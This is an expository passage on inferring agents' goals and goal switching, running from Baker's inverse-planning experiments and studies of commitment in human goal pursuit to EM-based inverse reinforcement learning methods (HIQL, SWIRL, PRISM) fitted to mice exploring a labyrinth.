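*Action understanding as inverse planning* tests whether people judge goals in this way. Baker and colleagues compared four models, the first three of which correspond to the explanations for why the woman in the street turned round. In M1, the goal is constant. In M2, the goal can change, as in the corridor. In M3, the final goal is constant, but there may be a subgoal on the way, such as posting a letter. The fourth model, H, is a rule of thumb that the agent's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. H is equivalent to M2 with the goal redrawn before every step, so it uses only the last movement.

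The researchers ran three experiments with volunteers from a pool at MIT. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with the average judgement. The researchers repeatedly fitted each model to a random sample of the judgements and measured the correlation on the rest, so that models with more parameters had no unfair advantage.

| Experiment | People | M1 (one goal) | M2 (changing goals) | M3 (subgoals) | H (last movement) |
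|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Current goal | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2. Earlier goal | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3. Future path | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1, people watched a dot move through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals, with A in the top right corner, B in the bottom right and C in one of four places. A wall stood in the way, rising from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway along the path, and people rated how likely each goal was.

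People's ratings took account of routes the alien could have taken but didn't. If the wall was solid, an alien going round it could equally well have been heading for A or B. If the wall had a gap, people gave B a lower rating, because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. When such an alien then turned towards B, people quickly switched to rating B as the more likely goal. M2 reproduces this switch by inferring that the goal has changed.

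Under M1, turns like this can only be noise, so M1 fitted best with a careless agent (β = 0.5). M2 fitted best with a more careful agent (β = 2) and a 0.25 chance of drawing a new goal before each step. The draw can return the current goal, so with three goals the probability of switching is about 0.17. This value is only a rough guide to how often people expect goals to change, because M2's predictions correlated above 0.9 with the ratings at every setting the researchers tried.

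H did almost as well as M2, although it has no memory, because in most of the animations the last movement pointed to the same goal as the whole path. The two models differed in mazes with a gap in the wall, when the alien had passed the wall and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well. If it had gone round the wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because they remembered the gap it hadn't used. H rated the two about equally. If the alien's next step was clearly towards B, people's judgements shifted towards B at once, as did those of M2 and H. M3 shifted only partly, and M1 still favoured A. Only M2 matched people's judgements both before and after the turn.

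In Experiment 2, a new group of people saw a longer stretch of each path and rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at a marked earlier point. Their ratings varied along the path, and smoothing with M2 reproduced them well. M1 and M3 did badly because they assume that the final goal never changes, so they give the same answer for every point on a path.

People seem to have made only moderate use of the later movements. Baker and colleagues reported in 2007 that the retrospective ratings correlated at 0.89 with the ratings people had given at the same points without seeing what came next. M2's best setting also moved towards H, with a 0.65 chance of redrawing the goal before each step. The task may have encouraged this, because the researchers had told this group that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go, and asking about an earlier goal may suggest that it differed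 from the later one.

### Attributed goals and real ones

Like the food-truck experiments, these test how people attribute goals, not whether the attributions are true. For each path in the first two experiments, the researchers chose one destination and a way past the wall, so the turns that people interpreted as a change of mind did not come from a change of goal. M2 and the participants could make the same mistake about a real agent.

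Baker similarly notes that inverse planning in general gives the best possible inferences only if real agents behave as its planning models assume. The experiments are evidence that people expect others to act nearly optimally in simple tasks such as finding a way through a maze. Whether people do act that way needs separate tests, and earlier research had found that people often overestimate how rational others are.

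The correlations also do not show how people arrive at their judgements. Participants may have used a theory of how rational agents behave, as the models do, but they could also have imagined what they would do in the alien's place or drawn on long experience of watching others move. Baker suggests looking for situations where people act differently from how they expect others to act. If people predict others by imagining themselves in the same position, their predictions should contain the same errors as their own behaviour.

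### Why arbitrary changes predict poorly

In Experiment 3, people predicted a new path, as in the earlier study with the mouse and the cheese. They saw an alien travel all the way to a single marked goal from up to four starting places. In some conditions it always went through the same unmarked square first, even when this took it well out of its way. In others it took a direct route, or turned only to get round a wall. After each example, people saw two possible paths from a new starting place, one direct and one through the square, and rated which the alien was more likely to take.

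When the alien kept making the same detour, people expected it more strongly with each example. A large detour raised this expectation more than a small one, because it is harder to explain as an accident. M3 reproduced this pattern with a correlation of 0.96. In M3, as in the model of the mouse, the detour is part of one constant goal. M1 always predicted the direct route, so its predictions were unrelated to people's ratings.

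M2 reached only 0.54, even after the researchers made two changes to help it. The original M2 could not carry what it learned from one path to the next, so they let it learn how often the alien chooses each goal. They also reduced the possible goals to two, the marked one and the unmarked square. M2 could then learn that the alien heads for each about half the time, but not that it always heads for the square first.

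Suppose an agent in the corridor starts at position 5 every morning, fetches a coffee from the café at 0 and takes it to the library at 10. M2 can explain each morning with a single change of goal, but it learns only that the agent draws the café and the library about equally often. If the agent starts at position 3 one day, M2 therefore gives left and right nearly equal probability for the first step. It also gives the agent the same chance of changing its goal at position 2 as at the café. M3 predicts three steps left and then ten right, apart from missteps.

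An observer who doesn't know which model applies can choose the one that makes all the observed paths most probable, averaged over its possible goals and parameters. In the corridor, this meant comparing 0.040 with 0.011. When Baker and colleagues compared the models on the paths from each experiment, M2 made the paths most probable in Experiments 1 and 2, and M3 did in Experiment 3. In each experiment, the same model also best matched people's judgements. The researchers suggest that people choose between kinds of explanation in a similar way. Three experiments are thin evidence for this, but it would explain why no single model matched people best throughout.

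The comparison also shows that a model can explain past behaviour fairly well and still predict future behaviour poorly. In Experiment 3, the log probability of the paths was −457 for M1, −294 for M2 and −237 for M3. M2 explained the paths far better than M1 because it could treat each detour as a change of goal, but its predictions still correlated poorly with people's expectations. The aliens never took a further path, so the experiment can't show whether M2 or people would have been right. But M2 would mispredict a real agent with a regular errand, because it would treat each errand as another change of goal.

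M2 can represent how often an agent changes its goal and how often it draws each one, but not what prompts a change or which goal comes next. The agent with the stack of goals turned back at the café because it had finished there and still had to go to the library. An observer who knew its rule could have predicted that turn as soon as the agent set off for the café. With a constant switching probability of 0.1, a change is no more likely at the café than anywhere else in the corridor.

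## How an agent selects its goals

To predict when an agent will change goals and what it will choose next, an observer needs a rule for how the agent's situation affects its choice. An agent may weigh the reward of each goal against the time and effort needed to reach it, learn from experience which goals are worthwhile, save effort by not comparing them, or stick with a goal once it has chosen one. Real agents may do all of these, but an observer can look for situations in which each would lead to different behaviour.

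### Reward minus cost

Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum propose that people explain each other's choices by assuming that everyone tries to get as much reward as possible for as little cost. They call this the naive utility calculus, where "naive" means that it describes everyday thinking. As a selection rule, it gives each goal a utility that depends on where the agent is:

U(g, s) = R(g) − C(g, s)

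R(g) is the reward for reaching goal g, and C(g, s) is the cost of getting there from position s.

Suppose the agent in the corridor values the café at 8 and the library at 10, and each step costs 1. From position s, the library has a utility of 10 − (10 − s), or s, and the café has a utility of 8 − s. If the agent makes a Boltzmann-rational (or "softmax") choice between them, it chooses the library with probability

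P(library | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2s − 8)))

Here β measures how reliably the agent picks the better goal. It could differ from the β for single steps, but both are 1 in this example. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones, one based only on the rewards and the other only on the distances.

| Position | Utility of library | Utility of café | P(library), reward minus cost | P(library), reward only | P(library), distance only |
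|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.018 | 0.881 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

An agent that weighs reward against cost usually goes to the café from position 2 and to the library from position 5, using the same rule in both places. An agent that drew its goals with fixed probabilities, as in the switching model, would choose the library equally often from every position. Position 5 is a poor place to tell these agents apart because the two goals are equally far away there, so an agent that ignored distance would choose the library just as often.

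At position 4, the agent chooses the café half the time and the library half the time. The library is two steps farther away, so its reward must exceed the café's by the amount the agent loses in taking two more steps. An observer can work out this difference without knowing β, because the agent is indifferent at the same position for every β above zero. The observer can't work out the rewards themselves, because any pair with the same difference, such as 108 and 110, would lead to the same choices.

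An observer learns most from a single choice when it takes the agent extra effort. An agent that always took the better option would go to the library from position 2 only if it valued the library at least 6 more than the café. If it goes to the café, it may still prefer the library, but not enough to walk the extra distance. An observer who assumes that agents always choose what they like best would miss this possibility. *The naïve utility calculus* presents a Bayesian model that jointly infers how difficult an agent finds its actions and how much it values their outcomes. The model fitted people's judgements about moving agents better than models that infer only a goal. Like the earlier experiments on inverse planning, this is evidence only about how people interpret others.

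A selection rule also gives the observer a better prior for inferring the current goal. If the agent starts at position 5, the library's prior probability is 0.881, and one step right raises it to 0.982. If the agent starts at position 2, one step right raises the library's probability only from 0.018 to 0.119, so the step was probably a mistake.

In a later version of the theory (2020), Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum distinguish desires, goals and intentions. The agent in the corridor desires both places. From position 5, going to the library alone is worth 5, while visiting both is worth only 3, because the walk from one end to the other takes ten steps. The agent therefore makes the library its only goal, though it still desires coffee. If the library were worth 12, an agent at position 2 would do best to make both places its goals. Visiting the café first would be worth 8 and visiting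 the library first only 2, so its intention would be to go to the café and then the library. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, report that this model predicted both how people inferred an agent's costs and rewards from its path and what they expected it to do in new situations.

### Values that the agent has learned

Rewards may change as an agent gains experience. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) treat selecting a goal as a choice based on value, like choosing an action. An agent may learn a goal's value by pursuing it, predict it from general knowledge, or infer it from what other people pursue. Someone might decide to become a doctor because they expect a good salary or because a parent is a doctor.

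A common rule for learning from experience moves the estimated value part of the way towards the latest result:

V(g) ← V(g) + α [r − V(g)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent walks to the library and finds it closed. Its estimate of the library's value falls from 10 to 5. The next time it starts at position 5, it chooses the library with probability 0.047, and its point of indifference has moved from position 4 to 6.5. If it goes again and the library is open, the estimate rises to 7.5.

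The agent's decision model hasn't changed, but an observer who didn't know about the closed library would see an unexplained change of preference. To predict an agent that learns, the observer has to know what happened on its earlier trips as well as where it is now.

Molinaro and Collins review some experiments in which people returned to tasks at which they had succeeded, and others in which people moved on to harder goals as they improved at easier ones. People may move on because they value learning progress, the rate at which their performance improves. An agent that values success will keep choosing a goal it has mastered, whereas one that values progress will drop it. Both will avoid a goal at which they always fail. An observer can therefore best tell which of the two an agent values by watching what it does after it has become good at something. Some choices may fit neither pattern,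 because people also try out goals for no particular reason, including goals they have just invented.

### When comparing goals takes effort

The rules above assume that the agent can compare its goals for free. Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, start from the opposite assumption. They point out that an agent with unlimited time to think would have no need of goals, because it could choose whichever series of actions had the highest expected utility over its whole life. People can't do this, so they break life into smaller problems, such as finding something to drink. A resource-rational agent makes the best use of limited time and attention. It chooses the way of deciding, h, that has the highest value of

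expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of the time and attention that h takes

Suppose an agent in the corridor is heading for the library from position 3. Switching to the café would gain it 2. If comparing the goals again takes as much effort as three steps, the agent does better to keep walking. From position 1, switching would gain 6, so the comparison would be worth the effort. An agent that compares its goals only when the gain exceeds the effort ignores small advantages and responds to large ones, and it persists more when thinking is harder. It can't know the exact gain before making the comparison, so it needs a cue that takes little effort to check, such as being far from where it expected to be.

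Prystawski and colleagues tested the principle of resource rationality on how people pursue goals. People ran a simulated farm and tried to bring it to a target state by adjusting nutrients, herbicides and pesticides. They were much less efficient than an optimal controller. Models with limited attention or limited planning predicted their behaviour better than both the optimal model and simple rules of thumb that were not resource-rational. Because the researchers set the target, the experiment is only indirect evidence about how people choose goals.

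### Persistence and commitment

Commitment means keeping a chosen goal even when a fresh comparison would favour another. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions work this way. They let people rely on earlier deliberation instead of deliberating again at every moment, and they make people's future actions more predictable to themselves and others.

*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) proposes that the brain values things differently before and after it adopts a goal. People weigh costs and benefits carefully while selecting a goal, but once they are pursuing it, progress towards it matters most. For example, people may deliberate over which film to watch, but they rarely walk out of a bad one. On this theory, people abandon a goal mainly when they stop making progress, so a lasting setback should be more likely to end the pursuit than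 a slightly better option would.

Persistence alone doesn't show that an agent is committed. Each step towards a goal raises that goal's utility by 1 and lowers the other's by 1, so an agent that chooses its goal afresh at every step, with no memory of its earlier choice, can look very determined. For example, if it sets out from position 5 for the library, then at position 6 it will choose the library again with probability 0.982.

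Now suppose something pushes the agent back to position 3. If it chooses afresh, it will choose the café with probability 0.881, while a committed agent will head for the library again. The observer sees only the agent's steps, and must allow for some being away from its goal. At position 3, a step right has a probability of 0.881 if the agent is fully committed to the library and 0.210 if it chooses afresh, so seeing that step favours commitment by a factor of about 4.2. At position 6, the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.867, so the factor is only 1.02.

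Commitment may also be partial. A simple way to represent this is to add a bonus, κ, to the utility of the current goal. For an agent that is already heading for the library,

P(keeps the library | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2s − 8 + κ)))

With κ = 0, the agent chooses afresh at every step. With κ = 4, it keeps the library as its goal with probability 0.881 at position 3 but only 0.119 at position 1. As κ grows, the agent approaches complete commitment. The same formula could describe an agent that dislikes the effort of switching, so κ measures how strongly an agent persists but not its reason for persisting.

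### Pushing people off course

Cheng and colleagues ran this kind of test on people. Fifty students at Zhejiang University moved a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants equally far from the start. The researchers asked the students to take as few steps as possible and offered a bonus for doing so, but said nothing about sticking to a choice. They warned the students that on each step the character had a 10% chance of drifting at random to a neighbouring square.

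In the first nine rounds, the drifts were random. In the tenth, when the student first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the character one square in the opposite direction. This left the restaurant they had moved away from two steps nearer than the other. Even so, 35 of the 50 students (70%) went to the one they had first headed for. In questionnaires afterwards, none reported noticing anything unusual about the last round.

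The researchers ran the same round 50 times with an MDP agent, which received a reward for reaching either restaurant and chose its steps by the Boltzmann rule, and it never went to its original destination. Random drifts in the earlier rounds sometimes created similar situations, with similar results. When a drift left the restaurants equally far away, people kept their original destination in 30 of 41 cases and the MDP agent did in 26 of 52. When a drift left the original destination farther away, people kept it in 12 of 14 cases and the agent did in 0 of 10.

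Cheng and colleagues conclude that intention is a mental state distinct from desire, and that researchers should be cautious about using MDPs to model people with conflicting desires. But their results rule out only the particular MDP agent they simulated, whose state was only its position, so that an earlier choice could make no difference to a later one. An MDP agent will also persist with a goal if its state includes its current goal and changing that goal reduces its reward. An observer should therefore include the previous goal among the inputs to the selection rule.

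The researchers also tested whether people would give up options they no longer intended to use, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. Twenty people repeatedly came to a junction between two equally short paths. One path led to only one of two restaurants, while the other kept both within easy reach. The MDP agent showed no preference. People had no clear preference when the junction came at the start or after one step, but they took the path to a single restaurant 65% of the time when the junction came after two steps, 86% after four and 80% after six.

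In an online replication with 31 people, 64% of choices after four steps were for the single-restaurant path, compared with 34% at the start. Another 30 people saw the same junctions with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both paths kept both options open. They had no significant preference for either path, so the layout of the walls can't explain the result. People seem to keep their options open until they have made up their minds, and then prefer to close them.

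This makes the goals of committed people easier to infer. When Cheng and colleagues applied inverse planning to the paths from these experiments, it assigned a high probability to the true destination sooner for people than for the MDP agent, which was more likely to take a path that fitted both goals.

A final experiment tested whether people commit to a goal before they start pursuing it. Twenty people played a game like Pac-Man with two dots on the screen. Whenever they ate one, a new dot appeared, so they always had a choice between an old dot and a new one. When both were equally far away, they chose the old dot slightly more often, with odds of about 1.34 to 1. They chose an old dot that was five steps farther away in 17% of rounds, but a new dot that was five steps farther away in only 4%.

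Cheng and colleagues interpret this as people planning their next goal before completing the current one. The commitment was weak, since being the old dot counted for a little less than one step of distance in their regression across all distances. People also set off about 50 milliseconds sooner for old dots than for new ones. This fits a plan made in advance, but people had also had longer to notice where the old dot was.

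### Why people persist

If people persist with a goal because comparing goals takes effort, they should persist less when they have time to think. In *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues added a pause after every drift. With a pause of either two or five seconds, 30% of people kept their original destination, compared with 70% without a pause. This supports the resource-rational explanation, but the researchers were still collecting data and had only 20 people in each pause group. Some people without a pause may also have kept their destination because they had already planned their next few key presses.

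Other findings fit this explanation less well. Even after a pause, 30% of people took the longer route on a map with no obstacles, where finding the nearer restaurant takes almost no thought. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study by Chu and Schulz in which adults and young children chose which of two characters to help, such as a hungry or a lost kitten. They tended to stick with their choice even after it became the less efficient one, in a task designed to need very little thought. The preference for open paths at the start of a journey also fits poorly, because keeping both restaurants as options takes more planning than heading for one.

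People may also persist because others are, or might be, watching. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with 50 people in each of four situations.

| Situation | Kept the original destination |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Playing beside a simulated agent, which they believed was a person | 88% |
| Playing beside another person | 92% |
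| Playing alone while someone sat in the room reading a book | 86% |

The effect looks large, but its size depends on the figure for people who were alone, which was 56% here and 70% in the original experiment. The paper on pauses also reports 86% for people with someone else in the room, possibly from the same participants. The difference between 86% and 70% was just short of statistical significance.

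The other player also influenced which goal people chose. Although the researchers had told participants that it made no difference if both players went to the same restaurant, participants went to a different one from the simulated agent in 70% of rounds. They did this mainly when the agent had shown its destination first or at the same time, as if the agent had claimed the restaurant. An observer who ignored the other player would see these choices as arbitrary.

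*Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a model in which people act as though someone were watching even when they are alone. The simulated agent starts by giving its two possible goals equal weight. After each step, it applies inverse planning to its own path to work out which goal an imagined onlooker would infer. Once the probabilities of the two goals differ by more than 0.08, for example 0.55 and 0.45, it picks one at random with these probabilities. It then plans for that goal alone, with an extra reward for moves that make the goal obvious to the onlooker.

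The agent's preference for single-restaurant paths grew with the number of steps before the junction, much as people's did. Its choices correlated with people's at 0.98, but the researchers had fitted two of the model's parameters to those choices. They also tested the agent, without refitting it, in a round that pushed it back to a point equally far from both restaurants. It returned to its original goal in 90% of runs, compared with 95% of people and 55% of runs for a version that never commits. This is a fairer test of commitment, but it is little evidence for the model's imagined onlooker, because any strongly committed agent would pass it.

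### Where the value of a goal comes from

The corridor example takes the values of 8 and 10 for granted, but in an ordinary MDP the goal determines the rewards. If the agent's goal is the library, reaching the café earns it nothing, so the library always has the higher value, and the reverse is true if its goal is the café. To choose between them, the agent needs a common scale that doesn't depend on which goal it already has. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, therefore call value-based accounts of goal selection circular, because if goals determine what the agent values, its values can't also explain how it selects its goals.

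An observer who only wants to predict an agent's choices can partly avoid the question of where its values came from. For example, the observer can estimate the difference of 2 between the values of the library and the café from what the agent does around position 4. The origin of the values matters more when they change, or when the agent meets a goal it has never had to choose before.

Molinaro and Collins accept that their account is circular but think goal selection may actually work this way. An agent pursues a goal, finds success rewarding, and so becomes more likely to choose the goal again. This could help explain how interests and habits develop, and how drug use can lead to persistent pursuit of the drug. The circularity causes no contradiction if the agent chooses today's goal using values it learned from yesterday's. The process still needs a starting point, which basic needs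 such as hunger could provide.

Another reply is that the agent selects goals by meta-reasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. It applies a higher-level criterion that balances how much a goal would achieve against other considerations, usually the computation required. The resource-rational formula has this form. Amir and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the agent has its particular utility function, or why only computation counts against a goal when goals also take energy and have emotional and social downsides. If a further preference is needed to justify the criterion, that preference needs justifying too, and so on indefinitely.

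Amir and colleagues offer a different answer, based on what they call telic states. They define a goal as a ranking of possible patterns of experience. Patterns that rank equally belong to the same telic state. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there form one telic state. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form one state and the rest form another. Each goal therefore groups experiences in its own way, and an agent could choose between goals by comparing how useful their groupings are.

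One useful property is that the agent can actually get from its present behaviour to every telic state. Amir and colleagues call a goal's set of states "telic-controllable" if the agent can reach each one through a finite series of changes to its policy, none of them larger than a limit δ:

D(new policy ‖ old policy) ≤ δ

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the change alters the probabilities of the agent's possible experiences. If a telic state is out of reach, their algorithm adds an intermediate one as a subgoal. In the opening of a chess game, for example, checkmate is too remote to guide the next move, but developing the pieces is within reach. They argue that this approach avoids the endless series of preferences, because being able to reach the relevant states is useful whatever the agent wants.

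The criterion can explain why an agent prefers manageable goals to unmanageable ones, but it doesn't settle most choices between manageable ones, such as whether the agent in the corridor goes to the café or the library, both of which it can easily reach. On its own, the criterion would also favour having no preferences at all, since an agent that ranked every experience equally would have only one telic state and would already be in it. Amir and colleagues avoid this by trading controllability off against how finely the goal divides up experience. But then something has to determine how much weight a finer division gets, which is the same kind of question they raise about meta-reasoning.

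## Learning the goals and the switching rule together

In the corridor, the observer always knew the possible goals. Someone who watches a mouse wander through a maze for seven hours sees which way it turns at each junction, but not which places it values, how many goals it has, or what makes it switch goals.

To estimate the rewards behind the mouse's search for water with ordinary IRL, the observer needs to know when it was after water. But they need the rewards to work out, by filtering and smoothing, when the mouse was pursuing each goal. They therefore start with a guess at the rewards and the switching rule, estimate when each goal was being pursued, use that to improve the guess, and repeat until the estimates settle.

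### The hidden-intention MDP

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, set up the problem as a hidden-intention MDP:

⟨G, S, A, P, {r_g}, γ⟩

Here S, A, P and γ are the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP. G is a set of K hidden goals, each with its own reward function r_g. At every step the agent has one current goal and follows the Boltzmann rule for that goal's rewards. The observer no longer needs a separate β, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

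An "intention" in this literature is just one of these hidden reward functions. An agent could change it at every step, and it implies no commitment, unlike the intentions that Cheng and colleagues tested by pushing people off course.

The definition leaves out the selection rule σ(gₜ | zₜ, gₜ₋₁), which specifies how the current goal changes. Methods differ mainly in what they include in zₜ, the agent's wider situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a nearly identical model, called a "hidden-mode MDP", that includes the switching probabilities.

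### Expectation-maximisation

The usual way to alternate between estimating the two unknowns is expectation-maximisation (EM). The observer chooses the number of goals, K, and starts with a guess, often random, at the K reward functions and the selection rule. At this stage, the goals are identified only by number.

In the expectation step, the observer treats the guess as correct. They solve the MDP for each goal to get its policy π_k, and then calculate how probable each goal was at each step:

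wₜ(k) = P(gₜ = k | whole path, current guess)

If the next goal depends only on the previous one, the observer uses the forward-backward algorithm from the corridor example, and also records the probability of each pair of successive goals.

In the maximisation step, the observer treats these probabilities as data. A step with wₜ(1) = 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a step towards estimating goal 1. The new probability of switching from goal i to goal j is the expected number of such switches, divided by the expected number of steps at which the agent had goal i and could have switched:

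Λ(i, j) = Σₜ P(gₜ₋₁ = i, gₜ = j | path) / Σₜ P(gₜ₋₁ = i | path)

The new reward function for goal k is the one that makes the weighted actions most probable:

r_k = the r that maximises Σₜ wₜ(k) log π_r(aₜ | sₜ)

This last problem is ordinary IRL with weights. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, solve it without a lengthy search. Under the Boltzmann rule, the difference between two action values is the difference between the logarithms of the actions' probabilities:

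Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)

The observer can therefore estimate how often the agent takes each action in each place and turn these frequencies into differences in value. The observer can then subtract what the agent expects to gain later and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards.

The path "right, right, left, left" is short enough to follow through the whole procedure. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the observer knows that there are two equally likely starting goals, one at each end. They don't know how reliably the agent steps towards its current goal or how often it switches, so they start by guessing the values used earlier, 0.881 and 0.1 respectively. The expectation step then gives the same smoothed probabilities as before that the agent's goal is the library at each step, which are 0.886, 0.814, 0.186 and 0.114.

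These add up to 2 steps' worth of library-seeking, of which 1.7 were to the right, so the new estimate of reliability is 0.85. This makes the difference in action values log(0.85 / 0.15), or 1.73, instead of 2. The expected number of switches is 0.82, and the agent had three chances to switch, so the new switching probability is 0.274.

| Round | Chance of stepping towards the goal | Switching probability | Probability of the path |
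|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0.881 | 0.1 | 0.040 |
| After one round | 0.850 | 0.274 | 0.064 |
| After two rounds | 0.863 | 0.336 | 0.067 |
| In the limit | 1 | 0.333 | 0.074 |

No round of EM can make the observed path less probable. But after many rounds on this one path, the observer would conclude that the agent never missteps and switches goals one time in three. Four steps are far too few to support that conclusion, so researchers fit the model to many paths and test it on others they held out.

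The result also depends on the first guess. If the observer starts with two identical goals, every step counts equally towards both, so they stay identical. Other starting points can lead to a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Researchers usually run the procedure several times, and Ke and colleagues report results over ten runs.

### Four forms of switching

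The earliest of four methods that researchers have tried on the same mice does without discrete switches. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, mix a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every place, in proportions that drift over time:

rₜ(s) = Σ_k α_k,ₜ u_k(s), with α_k,ₜ = α_k,ₜ₋₁ + random noise

Here u_k is a map and α_k,ₜ is its weight at time t. A mouse can value water and home at the same time, and gradually come to care more about home. With 127 places and 20 time steps, two maps and their weights need 294 numbers, whereas a separate reward for every place and time would need 2,540. Ashwood and colleagues alternate between improving the maps with the weights held constant and improving the weights with the maps held constant, rather than using EM.

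Dynamic IRL records how rewards changed, second by second, but doesn't learn a rule for what changes them. It also uses the same weights for all the trajectories, so researchers first have to select trajectories that resemble one another. If half the mice turned abruptly for home after four seconds and the other half after eight, the shared weights would probably show a gradual change that didn't occur in any individual mouse.

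Zhu and colleagues use a Markov chain instead. In their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), the next goal depends only on the current one, with probabilities Λ(i, j). HIQL predicted the mice's behaviour better than dynamic IRL did, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that animals' goals change in steps. But the two methods also estimate rewards differently, so the difference in prediction may not come only from how they model changes in goals. In a simulated test, HIQL did better even when both methods had only one goal. Still, on the thirsty mice, adding goals helped HIQL a great deal and dynamic IRL only slightly.

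A Markov chain can't learn that the agent in the corridor changes its goal at the café. SWIRL, the method of Ke and colleagues, can, because it lets the switching probability depend on the agent's position:

P(gₜ₊₁ | gₜ, sₜ)

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, had already learned state-dependent transitions between reward functions. Ke and colleagues add a short memory by letting the rewards depend on the last L places, including the present one. With L = 2, for instance, arriving at a water port can be worth more than staying there. The memory requires a lot of computation, since the planner has to treat every sequence of L places as a separate state. In a maze with 127 places, L = 2 gives 16,129 possible pairs. Fitting took 15 to 30 minutes with L = 2, and two to three hours with L = 4 on a different graphics processor.

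Neither method can represent an agent that gives up after enough setbacks, unless the setbacks all fall within its short memory. Sheng and colleagues' method, PRISM, replaces the switching probabilities with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the path from one step to the next. At each step the network outputs a weight f_k for every goal. The expectation step multiplies this by the probability of the action under that goal:

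wₜ(k) = f_k(t) π_k(aₜ | sₜ) / Σⱼ fⱼ(t) πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

| Method | What determines the next goal | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | No discrete goal; weights drift with time | One planning problem per time step |
| HIQL | The current goal | nK² operations per path in the expectation step |
| SWIRL | The current goal and position | nK² operations, and a state space of size 127ᴸ in the maze |
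| PRISM | A learned summary of the path | nK operations in the expectation step |

Here n is the number of steps in the path. Sheng and colleagues present the fall from nK² to nK as an advantage of PRISM, but with three goals the reduction is at most threefold. On the maze data, the expectation step took only 0.03 seconds of a 1.92-second round, and estimating the rewards took nearly all the rest. More usefully, PRISM takes the past into account without multiplying the number of states. It finished in about five minutes on a laptop's graphics processor.

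### Mice in a labyrinth

In the recordings that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021, ten water-restricted mice moved freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 nodes arranged like a branching tree, and a mouse had up to four possible moves at each one. A water port at one of the end nodes gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had a reason to leave.

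Ke and colleagues cut the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. They fitted SWIRL to 80% of these, without giving it the locations of the water or the entrance, and found three goals. One had a high reward at the water port. Another, which they call "home", had a high reward at the entrance, and the third, "explore", had rewards spread over the rest of the maze. On a scale from 0 to 1, an exploring mouse at the port valued leaving at 1.0 and staying at 0.4, which fits the 90-second limit.

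Letting the switching probability depend on position improved predictions of the held-out trajectories, and so did letting the rewards depend on the mouse's history. The version with both features also divided the trajectories more plausibly. The stretches it assigned to the water goal consistently ended near a visit to the water port. Simpler versions switched rapidly between goals and assigned some stretches to water although the mouse never reached the port. Since the method was not given the port's location, this is reasonable evidence that it had detected a real feature of the mice's behaviour.

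Fitting PRISM to the same 238 trajectories with K = 3 produced similar water, home and exploration goals. PRISM's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for a single constant reward function. This score is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the mouse's actual action, so a score closer to zero is better. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probabilities are about 0.52, 0.48 and 0.42, respectively.

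The SWIRL figure is for L = 2. Ke and colleagues found that L = 3 and L = 4 predicted the mice's behaviour better, though they divided the trajectories in much the same way. PRISM was therefore not shown to beat SWIRL's best version. The comparison also has a more serious problem.

### Whether PRISM predicts the action or already has it

A fair prediction of a mouse's next move can use everything up to that move but not the move itself. In the maze experiment, PRISM's network receives (sₜ, aₜ) at step t. It adds the learned codes for the place and the action, then outputs the goal weights f_k(t). The weights for step t therefore already depend on the action at step t.

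This does no harm to the aim of working out afterwards what the mouse was after, since smoothing uses the current action too. It matters when the researchers score predictions. Sheng and colleagues give no formula for their test score, but the natural candidate is the logarithm of the denominator in PRISM's expectation step:

Σ_k f_k(t) π_k(aₜ | sₜ)

If this is what they used, the score doesn't measure prediction. If the agent in the corridor tosses a coin for every step, nobody can predict its steps with a probability better than 0.5 on average. But a network that receives the step as an input can put all its weight on the library whenever the agent steps right and on the café whenever it steps left. The formula then gives 0.881 every time. The resulting values for left and right add up to 1.76, but the probabilities in a real prediction must add up to 1.

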